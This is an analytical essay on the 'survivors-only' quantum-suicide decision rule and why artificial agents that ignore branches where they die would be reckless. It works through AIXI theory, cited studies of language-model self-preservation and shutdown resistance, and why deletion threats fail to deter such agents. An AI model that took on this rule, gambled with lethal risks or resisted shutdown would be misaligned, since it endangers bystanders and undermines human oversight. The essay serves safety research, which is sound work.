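Ordinary expected utility can justify a very small risk of destroying everyone. An example on Practical Ethics supposes that the collider has a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity and otherwise makes every life X times better. Switching it on is worthwhile if X is more than about 1.000000001. If the chance of destruction were 99 percent, X would have to be more than 100. Under the survivors-only rule, any X above 1 is enough in both cases.

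Kent shows how easily experts can accept such risks for everyone else. One group of physicists put the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called this safe. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean an expected 120 deaths, and a risk at a second group's most cautious limit would mean 60,000. An early version of the second group's report described a limit of 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", but the group withdrew this claim after Kent criticised it. These figures are upper limits, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He objects that physicists and administrators chose the standard without involving the public or professional risk analysts. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to judge whether it meets them.

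The physicists at RHIC hoped to rule out a remote possibility of destruction, whereas a search by destruction is designed to kill people in branches that hold nearly all of the weight. Sorting ten items this way would kill everyone on Earth in branches with more than 99.9999 percent of the weight.

The collider post on Practical Ethics, which is playful in tone, argues in defence that people in each parallel world wired up their own accelerator of their own free will. That could be true of the engineers, but not of everyone else on the planet. The post also argues that if it were wrong to make your own world less likely, you should never play poker, because each deal has so many improbable outcomes. But dealing cards only divides the weight among branches that all contain a living player, whereas destruction leaves most of the weight on branches with no players.

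When a reader objects that wiping out other worlds conflicts sharply with our normal values, the author wonders whether those values are a good guide to how we should treat people in parallel worlds, who seem so remote from us. But when someone decides to start the experiment, the branches haven't separated yet, so the people who would die aren't remote. They are everyone alive on Earth, including children and people who have never heard of many-worlds. If the experiment used vacuum decay, they would also include any inhabitants of other planets that the bubble eventually reached.

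## Artificial agents that leave out their own destruction

A person who wanted to run a search by destruction would have to overcome their own fear of death and the objections of everyone who found out. A capable artificial agent might not have that fear or need to ask anyone. If it followed the survivors-only rule, it seems no level of danger would deter it.

### The argument

The worry depends on four premises:

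1. The agent believes that many-worlds is true.
2. Its values count only the branches where it has a successor.
3. It can build or get control of equipment that might destroy it suddenly and completely, along with everyone nearby.
4. Quantum events determine whether the equipment does so, and the agent survives in at least some branches.

Suppose the agent can get a result by a safe method, worth 10, or by a faster and more dangerous one, worth 10.1 to any successor. The agent counts only the value to successors that survive, which doesn't fall as the risk of death grows, so it chooses the dangerous method even if it has a successor in only a billionth of the branches by weight. For the same reason, it sees no value in reducing the method's risk of death.

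Only the premise about which branches count concerns the agent's values. Access to equipment is a matter of ability, and the other two premises are about physics. Knowing the physics would not make an agent reckless unless it also discounted the branches where it dies. An agent that accepted many-worlds but agreed with mortalists such as Carroll, Papineau and Wallace would be as careful as one that had never heard of the theory.

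An agent that ignores every outcome in which it dies is dangerous even without many-worlds physics, because it will gamble just as readily on an ordinary dice roll in a single world. Many-worlds matters mainly because an argument based on it might persuade an agent to adopt this rule.

An agent that follows the rule may seek out danger, not just tolerate it. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), an April Fools' paper, offers a fast method for solving NP problems to anyone willing to "wager the fate of all observers" on many-worlds. An agent that counts only the branches where it survives would treat the equipment for this method as a powerful computer.

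Turchin is less worried. If an advanced AI used a quantum lottery to reach its goals, he writes, it would "disappear from our world, which may be good". This holds if the lottery destroys only the AI. But an AI can have copies on many machines, and it leaves a branch out of its calculation only when no copy it regards as a successor survives there. An AI that had copied itself widely would therefore have to destroy more.

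Training may affect which copies a system regards as successors. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five language models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with something that can exist in several places at once, such as their parameters or their goal. When an identical copy was going to take over, these versions approved their own shutdown in 74 to 95 percent of responses, compared with 47 percent for the original models. When the replacement was an unrelated model, the versions that identified with their parameters approved only 18 percent of the time. The copies in these scenarios all exist in one world, so the experiment did not test how the models would treat other branches.

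### Death as missing probability

The theory of AIXI, an idealized learning agent, gives part of this worry a precise form. At each step, AIXI takes an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know what its environment is like, so it combines the predictions of a vast class of computable hypotheses, giving more credence to simpler ones.

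Some of these hypotheses are programs that at some point stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The predicted probabilities of the next percept can therefore add up to less than one. If ν is a hypothesis, h the history so far and a the next action, the missing probability is

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over every possible percept e

If there are two possible percepts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, L is the remaining 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the agent's chance of dying at that step, meaning that no further percept arrives. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so it can't act again without a new one.

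They then prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar picture of death. In that picture, the same environment has an extra state, which the agent enters with probability L and can never leave, and where it receives zero reward at every step. Every policy, meaning every complete plan for how to act, has the same value in both environments, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and the new state only adds terms that equal zero. AIXI therefore follows the death-as-zero rule, although its designers never assigned death a value.

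This is why the agent's behaviour depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. If a safe action earns 0.5 at every step, the agent avoids a fatal one, but if we subtract 1 from every reward, it takes the fatal action at once.

Even the proof that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death is a weak guarantee, as an example from Wyeth and Hutter shows. In their "perilous" environment, a safe action earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the agent's life before it collects the reward. Later rewards count for less, with the reward at step t multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth

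2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. But if we subtract 0.75 from each reward, the safe policy is worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42. Both rewards are still positive, yet the agent now prefers to face an even chance of death at every step.

### Rescaling the missing probability

Martin and colleagues also describe how to remove the missing probability, using a method named after Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind AIXI. At each step, the method divides each percept's probability by the total for all percepts, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. They call the resulting environment "safe" because nothing in it can kill the agent. They use it to describe what AIXI comes to believe, but don't study an agent that rescales from the start. Such an agent would be the closest counterpart of an agent that follows the survivors-only rule.

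The table compares the two kinds of agent in the perilous environment.

| Rewards for the safe and risky actions | Death as zero: always safe | Death as zero: always risky | Rescaled: always safe | Rescaled: always risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 11 and 12 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

An agent that counts death as zero becomes cautious if we raise all the rewards for surviving. An agent that leaves out death and rescales the remaining probabilities takes the risky action whatever constant we add to the rewards. Its chance of surviving is 1 in 1,024 over ten steps and less than one in a million over twenty.

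An agent that rescales step by step is harder to dismiss than one that rescales once over a whole plan. In the example with X, Y and Z, the survivors-only agent wanted to commit itself to X but later chose Y. The step-by-step agent values the plan with Y at 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1.1 = 0.55 and the plan with X at 0.5. It prefers Y both beforehand and afterwards, so it never pays to lock in its choice. Its expectations are still strange, since in a slow lethal process it would count on a very unlikely rescue at the last moment. But its earlier and later preferences don't conflict, so we can't rely on such a conflict to make a reckless agent ineffective.

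Wyeth and Hutter call this kind of rescaling the most common proposal for handling the missing probability. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Rescaling is harmless if the missing probability only reflects hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. But if it does match the chance of death, a designer who rescaled only to tidy the mathematics would accidentally build a reckless agent.

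Their own alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst about it. This protects the agent only if the worst outcome it can represent is at least as bad as death. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation the agent considers is a life in which it earns 1 at every step. On that assumption the risky policy is worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

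### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI doesn't rescale, but it can come to believe that it can't die. Suppose it considers two hypotheses: the true environment, which is dangerous, and the rescaled version, in which nothing can kill it. Both make the same predictions about what the agent will see if it survives. Each time it survives a risk, the odds in favour of the dangerous hypothesis are multiplied by the chance of survival under that hypothesis. If AIXI begins with odds of a million to one that the environment is dangerous and survives twenty risks that each had a 50% chance of killing it, the odds fall to about even.

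Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. Only its own death could be evidence for the hypothesis that its environment is dangerous, and it can't learn once it is dead.

It is reasonable to infer from survival that an environment is safe, and the mortalists in O'Brien's story about the reactors should have done so. But an agent that survives by luck in a dangerous environment will be wrong, and it will grow more confident the longer its luck lasts. An agent that considers only the outcomes it survives can be reckless without any such luck, because it can know exactly how dangerous an experiment is and still run it.

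AIXI also has to take risks before it can learn to ignore them. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another is always fatal. AIXI never takes the fatal action, so it gets no evidence that it can't die, and it continues to believe that the fatal action might kill it.

### Agents that damage themselves

A different problem with AIXI leads to similar behaviour. AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself, although any real agent would run on hardware inside that environment. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue published on LessWrong, argues that AIXI might therefore never understand that damage to its body could corrupt its memory. Hutter has suggested that a human could watch the agent and use rewards to teach it good habits. The human would have to punish the agent as soon as it started to do something dangerous, because it couldn't be punished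 after destroying itself. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice, because the agent would learn about its own body by watching itself act through a camera.

That may work for an agent that is merely ignorant. But Vladimir Nesov has suggested that an agent of this kind might also damage its hardware because its way of anticipating the future allows for quantum suicide. Better knowledge of its own body wouldn't fix this, because an agent that understood exactly which damage would be fatal could use that knowledge to choose which branches to leave out.

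Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents like AIXI whose environment can rewrite their code. They gave these agents a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own inputs. An agent that learns from rewards will use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. The only remaining threat to its reward is that something might replace its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise.

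The survival agent, whose only goal is to survive, can be too timid rather than reckless. It may permanently stop exploring after learning that one action temporarily deletes its program. But its caution depends on counting the futures in which it loses its code. If it ignored those futures and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, every action it had some chance of surviving would be worth exactly 1, so it would be indifferent to the danger.

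Ring and Orseau prefer an agent that seeks knowledge. It has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has made up. The possibility of death makes it more timid, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Under the survivors-only rule, this agent would be the most worrying of the group. It would still seek knowledge but have no reason to be timid, so it would choose the most informative experiment that left it any successor.

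### Values that count the missing branches

The most direct remedy is to make the agent value the state of the whole world and sum that value over every branch, in proportion to the branch's weight, including branches where the agent no longer exists. Suppose an intact world has a utility of 10, an intact world with the experiment's result has 10.1, and a destroyed world has 0. An experiment that destroys the world in all but a billionth of the branches by weight then has an expected utility of about 0.00000001. The agent declines it because leaving the world intact has a utility of 10.

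An agent with these values can care about everyone else's survival without caring about its own. If people shut it down and leave the world intact, it still values that future at 10, so it has no reason to resist. This matters because researchers also worry about agents that resist shutdown.

Assigning a utility to the agent's death is not enough. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised version of AIXI lets designers give any utility they like to a history that stops early, but a history contains only what the agent has done and perceived. It can be identical whether someone is about to quietly switch the agent off or the whole planet is about to be destroyed. A utility function defined on histories then gives both endings the same utility. To value them differently, the agent has to care about the world itself, as de Blanc argues people can.

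The same difficulty affects a tentative proposal by Martin and colleagues. They suggest designing agents that want to die, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it threatened humanity. They admit that such an agent would itself be a risk and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself. If its values concern only its own rewards, it has no reason to prefer the safe way to one that kills bystanders.

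As a remedy, Nesov proposes that an agent count the possible worlds where what happens depends on its decision, rather than those that contain a particular physical copy of itself. This would presumably include a branch where the agent's choice has killed it, because the agent would still be alive there if it had chosen differently.

### Penalties that don't work

Giving the agent a large penalty for dying has no effect under the survivors-only rule. V(survivors) contains no term for a death branch, so a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10 billion both disappear from the calculation. The penalty can work only if someone first changes the rule so that death branches keep their weight.

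Penalising injury could make matters worse. The agent leaves out successors that are destroyed but still counts damaged ones, so a near miss would be the outcome it most wanted to avoid. That would give it a reason to make its equipment destroy it more reliably.

Threats of deletion fail for the same reason. Suppose overseers would catch a forbidden act in branches with 99 percent of the weight, and would then delete every copy of the agent. If obeying is worth 10 and getting away with the act is worth 11, the survivors-only agent values the act at 11 and goes ahead. Now suppose the overseers leave the agent running but restrict it, so that being caught is worth 5. The act is then worth

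0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.06

and the agent obeys. The milder punishment deters it because it will still be there to suffer it.

People who followed the rule would also bargain badly. Turchin imagines offering a deal to an AI that wants to kill everyone. The AI would kill all of humanity instantly with probability 0.99 and leave everyone unharmed with probability 0.01. He says this would satisfy both sides, since the AI gets 99 percent of what it wants and humanity survives in some branches. If the alternative is certain extinction, a 1 percent chance of survival is worth taking under almost any rule. But people who counted only the surviving branches would see no reason to hold out for a 50 percent chance.

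### Reasons to think the danger remote

All of this applies only to a system with very unusual values. Most goals that people imagine for a dangerous AI don't fit the survivors-only rule. An AI that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, for example, has a reason to avoid reckless experiments, because branches where it has destroyed itself usually contain fewer paperclips. It may be dangerous in other ways, but it would gain nothing from a quantum lottery that leaves the amount of success in the winning branches unchanged. The rule suits an agent that cares about the average quality of its own future, and designers have no obvious reason to build one.

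Doubt about the physics also helps if the agent adopted the rule only because it believes in many-worlds. Let q be its credence in many-worlds, and suppose it counts death in the ordinary way if there is only one world. In the sixteen-player game, with utilities of 0 for death, 10 for ordinary life and 11 for riches, playing is worth

11q + 0.69(1 − q)

This exceeds 10 only if q is above about 0.90. But if riches were worth 20, a credence of about 0.47 would be enough, so doubt is a poor safeguard when the prize is large.

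The agent's equipment would also have to meet Tegmark's conditions that death be quick, complete and dependent on quantum chance. An agent with many copies would find complete destruction especially hard to arrange.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how language models reason about quantum suicide or similar gambles. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes test questions about predictors and games between exact copies. These are related problems in decision theory, but they don't involve a risk of death.

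Studies of ordinary danger suggest that current systems don't simply ignore their own destruction. *SurvAIval* (2026) examined AI agents that use tools. When the agents tried to preserve themselves, they cited their own fate in 37 percent of episodes, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. In one scenario, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent showed self-preservation in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. By contrast, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed an instruction to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal area. An agent could do that because it cares about the task or because it obeys instructions, so this isn't evidence that the models follow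 the survivors-only rule.

The designers of a reckless agent would probably also notice the problem early. If the agent accepted every gamble that favoured its survivors, it would destroy itself in branches with nearly all of the total weight, usually while its abilities were still modest. In most of those branches, its designers would be alive to see what had happened and would change the design. This safeguard works only while the agent's gambles are too small to kill its designers. A system that first acted on the rule after gaining access to something that could destroy everyone would give them no such warning.
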